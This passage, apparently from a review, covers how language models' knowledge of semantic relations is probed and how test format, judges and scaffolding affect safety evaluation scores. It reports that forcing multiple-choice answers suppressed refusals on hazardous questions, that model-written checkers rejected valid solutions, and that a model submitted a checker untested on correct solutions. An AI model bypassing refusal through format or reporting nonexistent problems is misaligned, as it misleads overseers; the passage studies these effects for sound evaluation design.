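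People and models may also leave out different things. Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026), in *The Grounding Gap*, repeated an earlier study of people by asking 21 models to list properties or associations for 293 abstract nouns. They sorted the replies into four kinds: sensation and movement, emotion and other inner states, social life, and verbal association. The models gave more verbal associations than people did and mentioned inner states less. Across the nouns, the best model's mix of properties correlated only 0.37 with people's, compared with an estimated 0.97 between two groups of people.

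The models did much better when the question named the dimension. For 751 nouns, they rated statements such as "I relate this word to emotion" on a scale from 1 to 7. The best correlation with people's ratings was 0.76, against an estimated human ceiling of 0.89. The two experiments used different words and categories, so the difference between 0.37 and 0.76 doesn't precisely measure the effect of the format. Still, a model that doesn't mention emotion when it lists properties of "justice" may have learned that people connect the two. Testing this would require both lists and ratings for the same words.

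## Looking for relations in a model's internal states

Nearly all the tests described so far rely on a model's answers or output probabilities. A probe is a small classifier that uses the model's internal states instead. Each layer of a language model produces a vector for every token, which later layers use. The experimenter trains the probe to predict a property from these vectors, such as whether one of two words names a kind of the other.

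### How a probe works

To probe for hypernymy, an experimenter can:

1. Collect true pairs, such as robin–bird and hammer–tool, and false ones, such as robin–tool.
2. Run the model on text that contains the words and record each word's vector at some layer.
3. Train a classifier to separate the true pairs from the false ones, leaving the model itself unchanged.
4. Test the classifier on pairs of words that it did not meet in training.

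The simplest probe joins the two vectors, x and y, and computes

s(x, y) = a · x + b · y + c

where training sets a, b and c. The probe accepts a pair if s is positive. If the two vectors come from separate texts, each word adds to the score independently, so

s(robin, bird) + s(hammer, tool) = s(robin, tool) + s(hammer, bird)

This probe can't accept both true pairs and reject both false ones, because the two sums would then differ. It can still score highly if words like "bird" and "tool" are common in the true pairs and rare in the false ones, because it then detects typical category words without comparing the two words in each pair.

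A bilinear probe multiplies the vectors instead:

s(x, y) = xᵀWy

In a bilinear probe, training sets the matrix W, and the effect of "bird" depends on the other word. The probe can therefore compare the pair, but it may also learn the shortcut if that shortcut works on the training data. The safest protection is to use the same category words in true and false pairs, as in robin–bird (true) and salmon–bird (false).

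### Did the model know it, or did the probe learn it?

A probe can also learn the task itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured this with a control task, in which every word gets a random label that it keeps wherever it appears. The language model can't have learned these labels, so a probe that predicts them must have memorised them. The difference between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity:

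selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes to identify parts of speech from the vectors of ELMo, an early language model:

| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| With one hidden layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes look equally good on the real task, but the second could have memorised most of its answers. Comparing layers by selectivity rather than accuracy can also change which layer seems to hold the information. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second was more selective (31.4 points against 26.0).

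*Understanding AI from the Inside*, a review from November 2026, still recommends control tasks, but they reveal little about shortcuts when all the test words are new. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) points out that the ideal system for a control task is a pure memoriser, which guesses the most common label for any new word. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) instead proposes measuring how many bits are needed to send the labels to someone who has the vectors. A probe that needs many examples or a complicated rule produces a longer code, even if its final accuracy is high.

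A control can also test for a particular shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) trained probes to predict whether copying a state from a model's written reasoning would recover the right answer. Early states worked more often than late ones, so a probe could have succeeded by detecting position. The researchers therefore shuffled the labels among states at the same position and trained control probes on the shuffled labels. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls. A hypernymy study could do the same by shuffling labels among pairs that share a category word.

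### Early hypernymy probes

*Relation Geometry in Semantic Space of Language Models* (Cao, Yamada and colleagues, 2026) reviews the early work, most of which used BERT. In 2020, Ravichander and colleagues trained a probe with one hidden layer to recognise hypernymy. Its accuracy was above 90% when only the category word was missing from its training data. When both words were missing, accuracy fell below 60%, close to chance, which showed that most of the apparent knowledge of hypernymy had come from recognising words.

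Later studies were more encouraging. In 2021, Limisiewicz and Mareček showed that about 20 dimensions of BERT's vectors were enough to predict a word's depth in WordNet's hierarchy and its distance from other words. But they only tested words that occurred in the same sentence. Lin and Ng found in 2022 that when a probe recognised both links in a chain, such as robin–bird and bird–animal, it also recognised robin–animal about 80% of the time. However, their training data included indirect pairs like robin–animal, so the probe could have learned transitivity from the examples rather than from BERT.

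### Relation geometry

Cao and colleagues designed their own study to close these loopholes. They took nouns from articles in which people had marked the sense of each word, and labelled pairs of nouns as unrelated or as having one of six WordNet relations. No word appeared in both the training and test data, and the two nouns in a pair never came from the same sentence. The training data contained no pair in both orders and no indirect pairs such as robin–animal.

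Their bilinear probe has one matrix for each relation. The matrix gives each word a direction in the vector space, and words that have the relation to that word should lie further along its direction than other words do. This requirement is looser than Proietti and Lenci's search for a single "part of" direction, because the direction can differ from word to word.

As a control, the researchers trained the same probe on random vectors, which could teach it only how common each label was. They subtracted its scores from the real ones. These are the results for Llama 3.1 8B, alongside fastText, an older method that gives each word one fixed vector whatever the context:

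| Relation | F1 above control, fastText | F1 above control, Llama | Right in both orders, above control, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hypernymy | 0.12 | 0.25 | 0.18 |
| Hyponymy | 0.13 | 0.22 | 0.17 |
| Holonymy | 0.14 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| Meronymy | 0.12 | 0.21 | 0.07 |
| Antonymy | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.05 |
| Synonymy | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.02 |

Llama's vectors separated the four asymmetric relations moderately well, but they were no better than fastText's at identifying opposites and synonyms. The other two models, ModernBERT and LLaDA, mostly scored lower than Llama. Unrelated pairs were the easiest to identify, and Llama scored 0.46 above the control on them.

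The scores in the last column suggest that the vectors encode direction weakly, but they are low partly because the probe often missed the relation altogether. Before the control was subtracted, Llama's F1 was 0.49 for hypernymy and 0.46 for hyponymy, and the probe was right in both orders for 25% of hypernymy pairs. A probe that independently recognised about half the pairs in each order would get both orders right about a quarter of the time, so this score doesn't show that the probe specifically confused broader categories with narrower ones.

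Relative to the control, the probe recognised part-whole relations about as well as hypernymy, but it was right in both orders for only 7% of part-whole pairs. It had far fewer examples to learn from, with about 350 pairs of senses for each direction of the part-whole relation and about 3,570 for each direction of hypernymy. Still, the low score fits with models' poor results on parts and wholes in the gloss-pair test.

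Transitivity was also weak. The probe learned from direct pairs such as gym–building and was then tested on indirect ones such as gym–object. Llama's score stayed more than 0.10 above the control for pairs two to six steps apart, but fell below the control at nine steps.

The researchers also removed either the word or its context from the vectors. For hypernymy in Llama, removing the word lowered the score by 0.17 on average, and removing the context lowered it by 0.06. In ModernBERT and LLaDA, the context mattered more. The main results come from each model's final layer and a probe that can find only linear patterns, so the models may encode more than the probe could recover.

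### Both words in one sentence

Diera and Scherp (2026), in *Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?*, got much higher scores by putting both words in one sentence, such as "The word dog relates to animal". They averaged the vectors of all the tokens and trained a linear probe to choose among five labels. The training and test words were again separate. These are its accuracies at the best layer of each model, where guessing would give 20%:

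| Relation | Pythia 70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonymy | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Hyponymy | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Hypernymy | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| Synonymy | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| No relation | 55% | 68% | 93% |

When both words are in the text, the model can combine them before the probe reads the result. This could explain much of the difference from the geometry study, where each vector came from a sentence without the other word. But the studies also differ in the layers used, the scoring and the balance of labels. Diera and Scherp did not subtract the score of a control probe, and their probe could have identified some of the opposites from a prefix such as "un-".

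They also reversed the pairs in the test data and swapped the labels "hypernymy" and "hyponymy" to match. In Llama, accuracy fell from 88% to 81% for hypernymy pairs and from 89% to 65% for hyponymy pairs. They conclude that models represent direction with a bias towards hypernymy.

Another possible explanation is that the probe partly learned what kinds of words were typical of the hypernymy and hyponymy sets, which contained different pairs. Reversing a hyponymy pair produces a hypernymy pair, so its correct label is the same as for the original hypernymy pairs. Yet the probe got 88% of the original hypernymy pairs right and only 65% of the reversed hyponymy pairs.

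The result is also better evidence of direction than the drop suggests. A probe that ignored word order would give a pair the same label in both orders, so its two accuracies could add up to at most 100%. Llama's add up to 169% for hypernymy and 154% for hyponymy. The limit is approximate because the best layer sometimes differed between the two orders, but both totals are far above it. Llama's internal states evidently contain a good deal of information about which word is the broader category when it processes both together.

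Diera and Scherp then used a sparse autoencoder, which represents each vector as a combination of a few features out of many thousands. In Llama, they selected the 256 features that a probe weighted most heavily for each relation. Adding a relation's features to unrelated pairs made the probe predict that relation in an extra 66% to 79% of cases. Removing them changed a correct label to a wrong one in 24% to 62% of cases. Random features had less than a tenth of the effect. The results for the two smaller models were weak.

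These experiments changed the probe's output, not Llama's. Some effect was almost guaranteed, since the researchers selected the features for their influence on the probe. The results show how heavily the probe relies on a few features, but not whether Llama uses them to answer questions, and Diera and Scherp don't claim that it does.

### Three methods on the same sentences

He, Nie and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models as Neurolinguistic Subjects*, compared probing with sentence probability and prompting. They used BLiMP for grammar and COMPS for concepts, with Chinese and German counterparts, and tested base and tuned versions of Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Qwen 7B. The probe used the vector of a sentence's last token to classify the sentence as acceptable or unacceptable.

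On average, scores were highest with probing, lower with sentence probability, and lowest with prompting. Syntax scores were 97% with probing and 56.1% with prompting. With all three methods, scores were lower for concepts than for grammar. Instruction tuning improved the grammar scores from prompting but barely changed those from probing, which suggests that tuning mostly affected how the models used information they already had.

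He et al. conclude that prompting measures performance, probing measures competence, and sentence probability falls in between. They even suggest that the probe could serve as a ground truth for competence. There are several reasons to doubt this.

The probe learned from labelled examples of the same contrast it was tested on, while the other methods used no such training. Training can teach a system what a test's labels mean, as in the study of research topics by Aggarwal and colleagues. COMPS also uses the same concepts in many pairs, so the probe could have benefited from seeing the same words in training unless the researchers kept the training and test concepts apart. Their description of the method does not mention doing this.

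Some of the grammar items had obvious shortcuts. On the ellipsis items, the probe already did well on Llama 2's input vectors, before the model had processed any context. At that point the last token's vector contains information about that token only, so the probe could separate good sentences from bad ones by their last word. The probe's success on these items therefore isn't evidence that the model understands ellipsis.

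The study's correction for shortcuts can't detect this. It gives each sentence a random vector, trains a second probe on those vectors and computes

corrected score = F × [1 + (0.5 − R) / 0.5] = 2F(1 − R)

where F is the real probe's F1 and R is the random probe's. If R is 0.5, the score doesn't change. But a random vector carries no information about the words in its sentence, so the second probe can't use a telltale last word even when the first one does.

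The probe is at a disadvantage in one respect because it has to judge each sentence alone, while the other methods compare the two sentences in a pair. The scores are therefore not directly comparable.

A follow-up, *XCOMPS* (He, Nie and colleagues, 2025), translated COMPS into 17 languages and applied the same three methods to the tuned version of Llama 3.1 8B. The model did better in English than in languages with less training data, such as Hungarian and Catalan. It scored high only with random foils, such as a wren in place of a toaster for "is used for heating food", and did worse with similar foils, such as a coffee maker. Probing scores therefore depend on the choice of foils, as sentence probability scores do.

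In *XCOMPS*, results from probing and sentence probability were also strongly correlated. He and colleagues take this to mean that probabilities closely track the model's internal representations, which is hard to reconcile with the earlier conclusion that probabilities fall short of measuring competence. The correlation could also arise because every method does worse in languages the model has seen less of, even if the methods disagree about particular items.

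The size of any gap between the methods in *XCOMPS* means little because the study reports the probe's F1 at its best layer but accuracy for the other methods. On a balanced set, a probe that labeled every sentence acceptable would have an accuracy of 50% but an F1 of 67% for the acceptable sentences.

A deeper problem with calling this competence is that competence is a capacity of the model itself, and a probe adds a classifier that the model doesn't have. The probe can find information that competence would require, but the model also needs a way to use that information.

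### Which kind of answer best matches the internal structure

Another approach is to measure how closely a model's behaviour in different formats matches the arrangement of its vectors. In *From Associations to Activations*, Schiekiera, Zimmer and colleagues (2026) tested eight tuned models with 7 to 14 billion parameters on two tasks that used the same 5,000 nouns. In the forced choice, a model saw a noun with 16 others and picked the two most related to it. In free association, it produced five words in response to each noun, and the researchers repeated this 126 times.

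They treated two nouns as similar if they drew similar responses, and compared this with the similarity of the nouns' vectors. These are the correlations, averaged over models and layers:

| Compared with a model's own vectors | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Average of the other models' vectors | 0.74 |
| Its forced choices | 0.43 |
| FastText vectors | 0.20 |
| Its free associations | 0.18 |
| BERT vectors | 0.11 |

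Forced choice matched the vectors much better than free association did. Schiekiera and colleagues attribute this to the amount of overlap in the data. In the forced choice, the model compared each noun with every other noun once, whereas free-association answers were scattered over an open vocabulary, so two similar nouns might share few of them. Forced choice was also the only task with an explicit question about relatedness, which is closer to what the comparison of vectors measures.

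Much of the 0.43 reflects structure that all the models share, since the other models' vectors predicted similarity far better than a model's own answers did. In a regression on new words, fastText, BERT and the other models' vectors explained an average of 56.9% of the variation in similarity. Adding both kinds of behaviour raised this to 58.7%.

The comparison has a more basic limit for relations because similarity is the same in both directions, so it can't show whether a wing is part of a bird or the reverse. Similarity can also miss differences between relations. Diera and Scherp found that synonyms and antonyms had almost equally similar vectors in Llama, although their probe identified the antonyms 98% of the time. Forced choice may reveal more about which concepts a model groups together but not be the best format for testing how the model relates them.

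### Changing the states to see whether the answer changes

The most direct way to find out whether a model uses some information is to alter that information inside the model and see how the output changes. Zhang, Meroño-Peñuela and Simperl (2026), in *Can LLMs Faithfully Solve Ontology Engineering Tasks?*, did this with two Qwen3 models. For example, they ran a model on Amsterdam, a city, and on Australia, a country, then copied part of the internal state from the Australia run into the Amsterdam run. If that part carries the category, the model should classify Amsterdam as a country but still output the Netherlands when asked which country Amsterdam belongs to.

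They searched for the part to copy by training on examples, then tested it on new subjects or new prompts. These are the best results on new subjects for the 8-billion-parameter model, using four neighbouring layers:

| Relation | Category answer changed as intended | Other answers preserved | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instance of, as Amsterdam to city | 57.7% | 75.6% | 66.7% |
| Subclass of, as a category to a broader one | 53.7% | 59.3% | 56.5% |

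The first column is good evidence that the altered states affect the model's category answers. The average is less impressive than it looks, because doing nothing would score 50%. The researchers kept only questions that the model originally answered correctly, so an unaltered model would change no category but preserve every other answer. The best single-layer method reached only 51.3% for broader categories, and the sparse autoencoder scored 39.7%. Zhang and colleagues conclude that one can change category information causally but only partly separate it from everything else the model represents about the subject. Either the model mixes the two, or the search methods are not precise enough.

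The study also doesn't test the direction of the relation, since it includes no questions about whether the broader category is a kind of the narrower one. It left out questions the models got wrong, so it can't show whether they had information about those questions that they didn't use.

### When the answer is wrong but the information is there

Hernandez, Wattenberg and colleagues (2023), in *Linearity of Relation Decoding in Transformer Language Models*, provide a clear case of unused information. They studied 47 relations, such as a musician's instrument or a fruit's colour, mainly in GPT-J. For each one, they approximated the step from the subject's vector s to the vector behind the answer, o, with a linear function:

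o ≈ βWs + b

The researchers calculated the function's W and b from the model's own computation on eight examples and chose one value of the multiplier β for each model. Because they did not train a separate classifier, the method was less likely to learn the task by itself. For 48% of the relations, the function reproduced the model's answer for most subjects. By running the function backwards, they could also edit the subject's vector to change the answer.

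The researchers then used false statements to induce errors in GPT-J. Some prompts stated a falsehood twice, such as that the capital of England is Oslo, and left a third statement unfinished. Others stated the falsehood once and told the model to repeat it exactly. They used 11,891 prompts of each kind, all about facts that GPT-J got right without the false statements.

| Prompt | Model's first choice correct | Correct answer read from the subject's vector |
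|---|---|---|
| False statement repeated | 2% | 54% |
| Instruction to repeat it | 3% | 63% |

When prompts steered GPT-J toward a wrong answer, the right one was still recoverable in more than half the cases from its internal state at the last mention of the subject. A wrong answer therefore did not mean that the model had lost the fact.

A failed probe is weaker evidence than a successful one. GPT-J correctly named the chief executives of 69 companies, but none of the linear functions the researchers tried matched more than 6% of its answers for that relation. The information must have been available to the model in some other form.

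Suppose a model agrees both that the wing is part of the bird and that the bird is part of the wing, but a well-controlled probe of its internal states correctly identifies the part in new pairs. Those states would contain the direction of the relation, so the model's errors would not come from a complete lack of that information. The model might still be unable to use it to answer this question or any other. An experimenter could test this by altering what the probe found and asking the question again. If the answers changed as predicted, the model could use the information, at least when it was strengthened. Otherwise, the probe might have found something that does not affect the answer.

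## What this means for the design of safety evaluations

Safety evaluations mostly rely on a model's answers, so their format affects their scores, just as it does in tests of whether a model knows that birds have wings. Many also require only a coarse judgement, such as whether it is acceptable to help with a request. Like a judgement that a sentence sounds odd, this verdict doesn't include a reason, and the model can get it right by reacting to an alarming word.

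### Role-swapped requests

Consider these two requests:

- "My cousin wants Rosa's password, and she wants to keep it secret. I want to help her, not him."
- "My cousin wants Rosa's password, and she wants to keep it secret. I want to help him, not her."

The two requests contain the same words, but the first asks for help for Rosa and the second asks for help against her. The question "Is it acceptable to help?" tests the judge's view of what is acceptable, while "Does this request ask for help for Rosa or against her?" tests whether the judge recognises the relation. A judge that reacts only to vocabulary gives both requests the same answer, whichever question it gets.

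Suppose a test contains 100 such pairs, and the judge should accept the first request in each pair and reject the second. These are the scores of four imaginary judges:

| Judge | Harmful requests only | All 200 requests | Pairs with both right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rejects anything that mentions a password | 100% | 50% | 0% |
| Guesses | 50% | 50% | 25% |
| Tells the requests apart in 60 pairs, rejects both in the rest | 100% | 80% | 60% |
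| Tells the requests apart in every pair | 100% | 100% | 100% |

A test with only harmful requests can't distinguish a judge that rejects everything from a perfect one. Pairing each harmful request with a harmless one, and giving credit only when the judge gets both right, does distinguish them, just as scoring by pair exposes a model that always answers "hypernym". If a judge's accuracy on individual requests is a, and a is at least one half, its pair score can be anywhere from 2a − 1 to a. For example, a judge with 80% accuracy could get both answers right in anywhere from 60% to 80% of pairs.

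Even a perfect pair score can come from a shortcut. A judge could pass every pair built on this template by rejecting requests that end in "her". Swapping the genders in half of the pairs and varying the wording would expose this shortcut.

The test also needs some requests for which the two questions have different answers. For example, if Rosa has broken into the cousin's email and he wants to lock her out, it is acceptable to help him against her. If every request against the named person is also unacceptable, the test can't show which question the judge is answering.

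### Multiple-choice and open-ended safety questions

Researchers noticed early on that safety scores depend on the form of the answer. *SC-Safety* (2023), a Chinese benchmark, used open-ended questions because a model can do well on multiple-choice safety questions and still respond poorly to open-ended ones. *Fake Alignment* (2023) compared published scores for common models, which averaged 94.94% on open-ended safety tests and 78.3% on multiple-choice ones. Those averages came from different tests, so the multiple-choice questions may just have been harder. *Fake Alignment* therefore introduced new questions, each with an open-ended and a multiple-choice version.

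*Safety Under Scaffolding* (Gringras, 2026) reports a substantial gap between the matched versions too. On another benchmark, SafetyBench, multiple-choice scores correlated with the safety of the text that models generate. These findings are compatible, since two formats can rank models similarly and still give different scores.

Gringras then measured the gap on 220 questions, each in both versions, using five models from February 2026. Each model answered every version once directly and once through a procedure that combined three of its own answers, for a total of 4,400 evaluations. Higher scores are safer or more accurate:

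| Benchmark | Questions | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy (agreeing with a user's opinions) | 70 | 33.7% | 53.3% | +19.6 |
| TruthfulQA (common misconceptions) | 30 | 79.3% | 85.0% | +5.7 |
| BBQ (social bias) | 60 | 94.3% | 99.2% | +4.8 |
| Facts about AI | 10 | 77.0% | 76.0% | −1.0 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 50 | 85.4% | 76.2% | −9.2 |

Models scored higher with open-ended questions on all three safety benchmarks but lower on MMLU, the control. The result for facts about AI is uninformative because, with only ten questions, the difference could plausibly be anywhere from −16 to +15 points.

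Guessing may account for much of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores on MMLU. A model that knew 76.2% of the answers and guessed the rest from four options would score about 82% on multiple choice. Some of the open-ended questions also referred to options that had been removed. Leaving out three of these questions reduced the gap from 8.8 to 6.0 points when the models answered directly.

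On BBQ, only about a fifth of the gap between multiple-choice and open-ended scores came from questions with no clear answer, so noncommittal answers are unlikely to explain most of it. On the 28 questions whose passage contains the answer, the models scored 91.1% with multiple choice and 99.3% with open-ended answers.

The sycophancy gap varied widely between models:

| Model | Multiple choice | Open-ended |
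|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 57.1% | 60.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 42.1% | 75.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 32.1% | 48.6% |
| Mistral Large 2 | 22.1% | 53.6% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 15.0% | 29.3% |

GPT-5.2 does best on multiple choice and Claude Opus 4.6 does best on open-ended questions. Averaging the two formats would hide this difference, because both models average 58.6%. Multiple choice shows the model the agreeable answer, which might explain the lower scores, but the experiment didn't test this.

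Changing a test's format can change which property it measures. Epifantsev, Antipova and colleagues (2026), in *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal*, gave two models with 8 billion parameters questions about hazardous subjects. The models almost never refused the multiple-choice versions, even for questions they often refused in open-ended form, and they answered those questions about as accurately as ones they never refused. The multiple-choice score therefore measured what the models knew but not whether they would refuse to share it. The exact refusal rates are less certain, because the study identified open-ended refusals by matching phrases such as "I can't".

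### Separating the format from the scoring

Gringras changed the scoring along with the format. A program read the chosen letter from multiple-choice answers, while another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, judged open-ended answers using different instructions for each benchmark. A lenient judge could have produced some of the higher open-ended scores. *Improving Cross-Format Robustness in Language Models with Multi-Format Training* (2026) points out that open-ended questions remove the shortcuts that answer options provide but make the result depend on a judge that may be biased or inconsistent.

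*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) explains how a judge's errors affect the score. If θ is the true share of good answers, the judge will on average pass a share

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀)

where q₁ is the share of good answers it accepts and q₀ is the share of bad answers it rejects. Suppose a judge wrongly rejects 10% of good answers and wrongly accepts 30% of bad ones. It would give 87% to a model whose answers are good 95% of the time, and 60% to one whose answers are good half the time. A true difference of 45 points would shrink to 27.

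The same formula can be used to estimate how lenient Gemini would have to be to produce the gaps between formats. If the models' true rates were the same in both formats and Gemini accepted every good answer, wrongly accepting about 30% of the sycophantic answers would produce the entire sycophancy gap. To produce the BBQ gap, Gemini would have to accept about 85% of the biased answers. Leniency is therefore a more plausible explanation for the sycophancy gap than for the BBQ gap. Gringras had a model check 30 of the BBQ answers and found no sign of leniency, but did not have people rescore the open-ended answers.

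If people label a sample of the answers, an experimenter can estimate q₁ and q₀ and solve for the true share:

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)

The sample should include answers from every model and format, since the judge's error rates may differ between them.

Simpler scoring can give misleading results. Another part of the study by Gringras used requests that a model should either refuse or fulfil, and an early version of the paper identified refusals by searching for keywords. Using keywords instead of a language model as the judge would have created, reversed or overstated four of five exploratory findings. With the model judge, an apparent 14.2-point drop for DeepSeek became a 3.6-point rise, and the rate at which parts of a system seemed to leak information fell from 39.3% to 4.4%. The keyword classifier tended to mistake long passages of reasoning for partial compliance. The model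 judge isn't perfect either, but a second model gave the same label to about 95% of the answers in a large sample.

A program can misread even a single-letter answer. In a side experiment, two software frameworks differed by 48 points, partly because a program mistook the pronoun "I" for an answer option. Correcting the mistake reduced the gap to 15 points. Gringras found the mistake by reading the raw answers, a check that any evaluation can include.

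### When software changes the question

Developers often run a model inside a scaffold, software that makes several calls to the model to complete a task. One scaffold in the same study, map-reduce, has the model split a task into parts and answer each in a separate call, then combines the results. Map-reduce lowered the average score on four safety benchmarks from 75.9% to 68.6%. Two other scaffolds, which kept the question intact, lowered it by less than one point.

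Splitting the task usually removed the answer options. In a sample of 150 runs, 75 of the original inputs contained options, but almost none of the calls that answered the separate parts did, even though the last call had to choose one of the options. When Gringras added the options to every call on two benchmarks, Claude Opus 4.6 recovered 91% of its loss, DeepSeek 66%, Mistral 63% and GPT-5.2 40%, while Llama 4 recovered none.

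Some of the apparent loss of safety therefore probably came from losing information about the question, although the fix also changed the instructions. This result is consistent with the higher open-ended scores on the same benchmarks, because a judge in the format experiment scored the open-ended answers directly, while the model in map-reduce had to turn answers to fragments of the question back into a multiple-choice answer.

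### Yes and no in moral judgements

Safety evaluations often ask yes/no questions, such as whether an action is acceptable. The verdict that "yes" expresses could influence a model's answer, but so could the word itself or its position, since prompts often list "yes" first.

Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, separated the components of yes-no bias using 20 moral dilemmas and ten models from the Claude, GPT and Gemini families. The experiment had 1.35 million trials across 23 combinations of model and reasoning setting. In each dilemma, one course of action does harm or breaks a moral rule for a greater good. Some prompts asked whether the model approved of an action and others asked whether it opposed the action. The prompts also varied whether "yes" or "no" was listed first.

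For each order, the bias is

d = P(favours the action | "yes" means in favour) − P(favours the action | "no" means in favour)

A model that gives the same verdict whatever the wording scores 0, and one that always answers "no" scores −1. The average of d over the two orders is the effect of the word, and half the difference between the two values is the effect of position.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 without reasoning scored −0.91 when "yes" came first. The effect of the word was −0.70 and the effect of position was −0.21, which implies a score of about −0.49 when "no" came first. The model therefore tended to choose both the word "no" and the second option. With "yes" listed first, it must have answered "no" more than 90% of the time when asked whether it approved. An evaluator who asked only this question would have concluded that the model disapproved of nearly everything.

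Neutral labels, as in "A for yes or B for no", help distinguish a bias towards the word "yes" or "no" from a bias towards the verdict it expresses. GPT-5.6 Luna without reasoning had almost no bias towards either word, but it favoured the affirmative verdict by 0.42. It tended to agree both that it approved of an action and that it opposed the same action. Changing the labels or their order didn't remove this effect.

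However, the effect depended on the wording of the question. In a further test, Huang rewrote the whole question instead of replacing "approve" with "oppose". The effect fell to between 0.07 and 0.13, with error ranges that included zero. The original result may reflect that pair of words more than a general preference for agreeing.

The biases were largest on dilemmas where a model was nearly undecided, so a test with only clear-cut cases could miss them. Reasoning reduced some of the largest biases but left others in place.

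Huang also let the models state a decision in their own words and had a second model classify it. In about 97.5% of 23,035 answers, the model committed to one course of action, and judges from two model families agreed on 99.3% of the answers they both scored. For a typical model, the resulting verdicts correlated at 0.87 with its numerical ratings of the same actions. They correlated equally strongly with its yes/no answers once Huang had balanced the wording and order. Yes/no questions can therefore still be useful if an experimenter asks every version and combines the answers.

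Free text is harder to classify when there are more than two possible verdicts. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) had four models judge whether the narrator, the other party, both or neither was at fault in everyday disputes from a Reddit forum. A model gave the same verdict under all three prompts in only 35.7% of cases. One prompt asked for no particular format, so another model had to classify the replies. Two people who did the same classification agreed on only 66.1% of a sample, so some of the inconsistency between prompts probably came from the scoring. But even when prompts offered a fixed set of verdicts, the models' verdicts matched across them only 67.6% of the time.

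In the same study, retelling a dispute from another point of view changed 24.3% of the verdicts, compared with 7.5% for small edits such as changing an irrelevant detail. Role-swapped tests need to allow for this, because if one request in a pair comes from the person at risk and the other from someone else, a change in the answer may reflect who is speaking rather than who would be harmed. The password example avoids this problem because the same person makes both requests.

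### Models as pass/fail judges

A model judge can err by accepting bad work or by rejecting good work, and a single accuracy figure doesn't distinguish these errors. *Beyond Consensus* (2025) tested model judges on feedback about 366 incorrect programs by high-school students. The judges accepted over 96% of the valid feedback but rejected less than 25% of the invalid feedback. Their ratings would therefore make the model that wrote the feedback look much better than it was.

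Yin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *VerifierBench*, found the opposite pattern when models wrote programs to do the judging. The benchmark has 222 tasks in which an agent calls tools, changes the state of a system or repairs code. For each task, a model received the instructions and wrote a checker that should accept every valid solution and reject every invalid one. The researchers then ran the checkers on 4,993 hidden solutions. These are the results for five of the 19 models:

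| Model | Valid solutions accepted | Invalid solutions rejected |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 | 70.2% | 83.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.4% | 94.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 56.5% | 96.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 31.7% | 82.5% |
| Doubao Seed 2.0 Mini | 21.1% | 89.5% |

The 19 models accepted 21.1% to 70.2% of valid solutions and rejected 79.2% to 96.3% of invalid ones. Yin and colleagues score each model by adding the two rates and subtracting 100, so that accepting everything or rejecting everything gives a score of 0. GPT-6 Astra scored highest, at 62.1.

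Checkers that rejected every solution to a task were common. In detailed records for nine models, they produced between 87.9% and 96.0% of each model's wrong rejections. In a banking task, for example, GPT-6 Astra's checker had a list of permitted tools that left out one the task allowed. All nine valid solutions used that tool, so the checker rejected them all. The model had tried the checker on a solution of its own that didn't use the tool, and submitted the checker before any correct solution had passed. In other cases, the models' own test solutions passed only because they shared the checker's mistaken assumptions.

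The two studies used different material, so they don't show that writing a checker makes a model stricter than judging directly. But in a safety evaluation, a judge that is too lenient would miss unsafe behaviour, and one that is too strict would report problems that don't exist.

Checkers in established benchmarks have faults too. Yin and colleagues started with 267 tasks and removed 45 because of confirmed defects in the original benchmarks. In 35 of the 45, the checker counted skipped tests as passes.

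### A design procedure

These results suggest a procedure for designing a safety evaluation. The role-swapped requests are the example, and each step includes its evidence.

1. Name the construct. The test could measure whether a model can tell whom a request would harm, whether it judges the request acceptable, or whether it helps. The results of Epifantsev and colleagues support keeping such things apart, since knowledge of hazardous subjects didn't predict refusal.
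2. Cross two questions with two ways of reading the answer, as in the table below. The evidence for this step is partial. Gringras and Huang show that the form of the answer matters, but neither study also compared an acceptability question with a relation question on the same material.
3. Balance the answers. Each answer should be right equally often, and each should appear equally often under every label and in every position. Some cases should be close calls. The evidence for this step is good, because Huang measured the biases separately in current models.
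4. Add reversed and unrelated items. A pair should count only if both answers are right, and the test should allow the answer "neither" for requests such as one that mentions Rosa and the cousin but asks how password managers work. The evidence comes mainly from tests of concepts, where reversed pairs exposed biases that single questions had hidden. Yin and colleagues also recommend testing whether a checker accepts different valid solutions, although they did not measure how much this would help.
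5. Report each format separately, along with the rates at which the judge accepts good answers and rejects bad ones. The evidence for this step is good. The sycophancy results show that a change of format and scoring can change which model looks safest, and the work on judges shows that the two error rates can differ greatly.
6. Check the results against behaviour in use. Experimenters should send the requests to the model inside the software that people will use and record whether it helps. The map-reduce results show that software can change the outcome. They don't show which test format best predicts what a model does in use.

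For the password requests, the second step could use these four questions:

| | Fixed answers | Free text |
|---|---|---|
| Acceptability | "Is it acceptable to help? Answer yes or no." | "Should an assistant help with this? Explain." |
| Relation | "Is this request for Rosa, against Rosa or neither?" | "Who would gain and who would lose if you helped?" |

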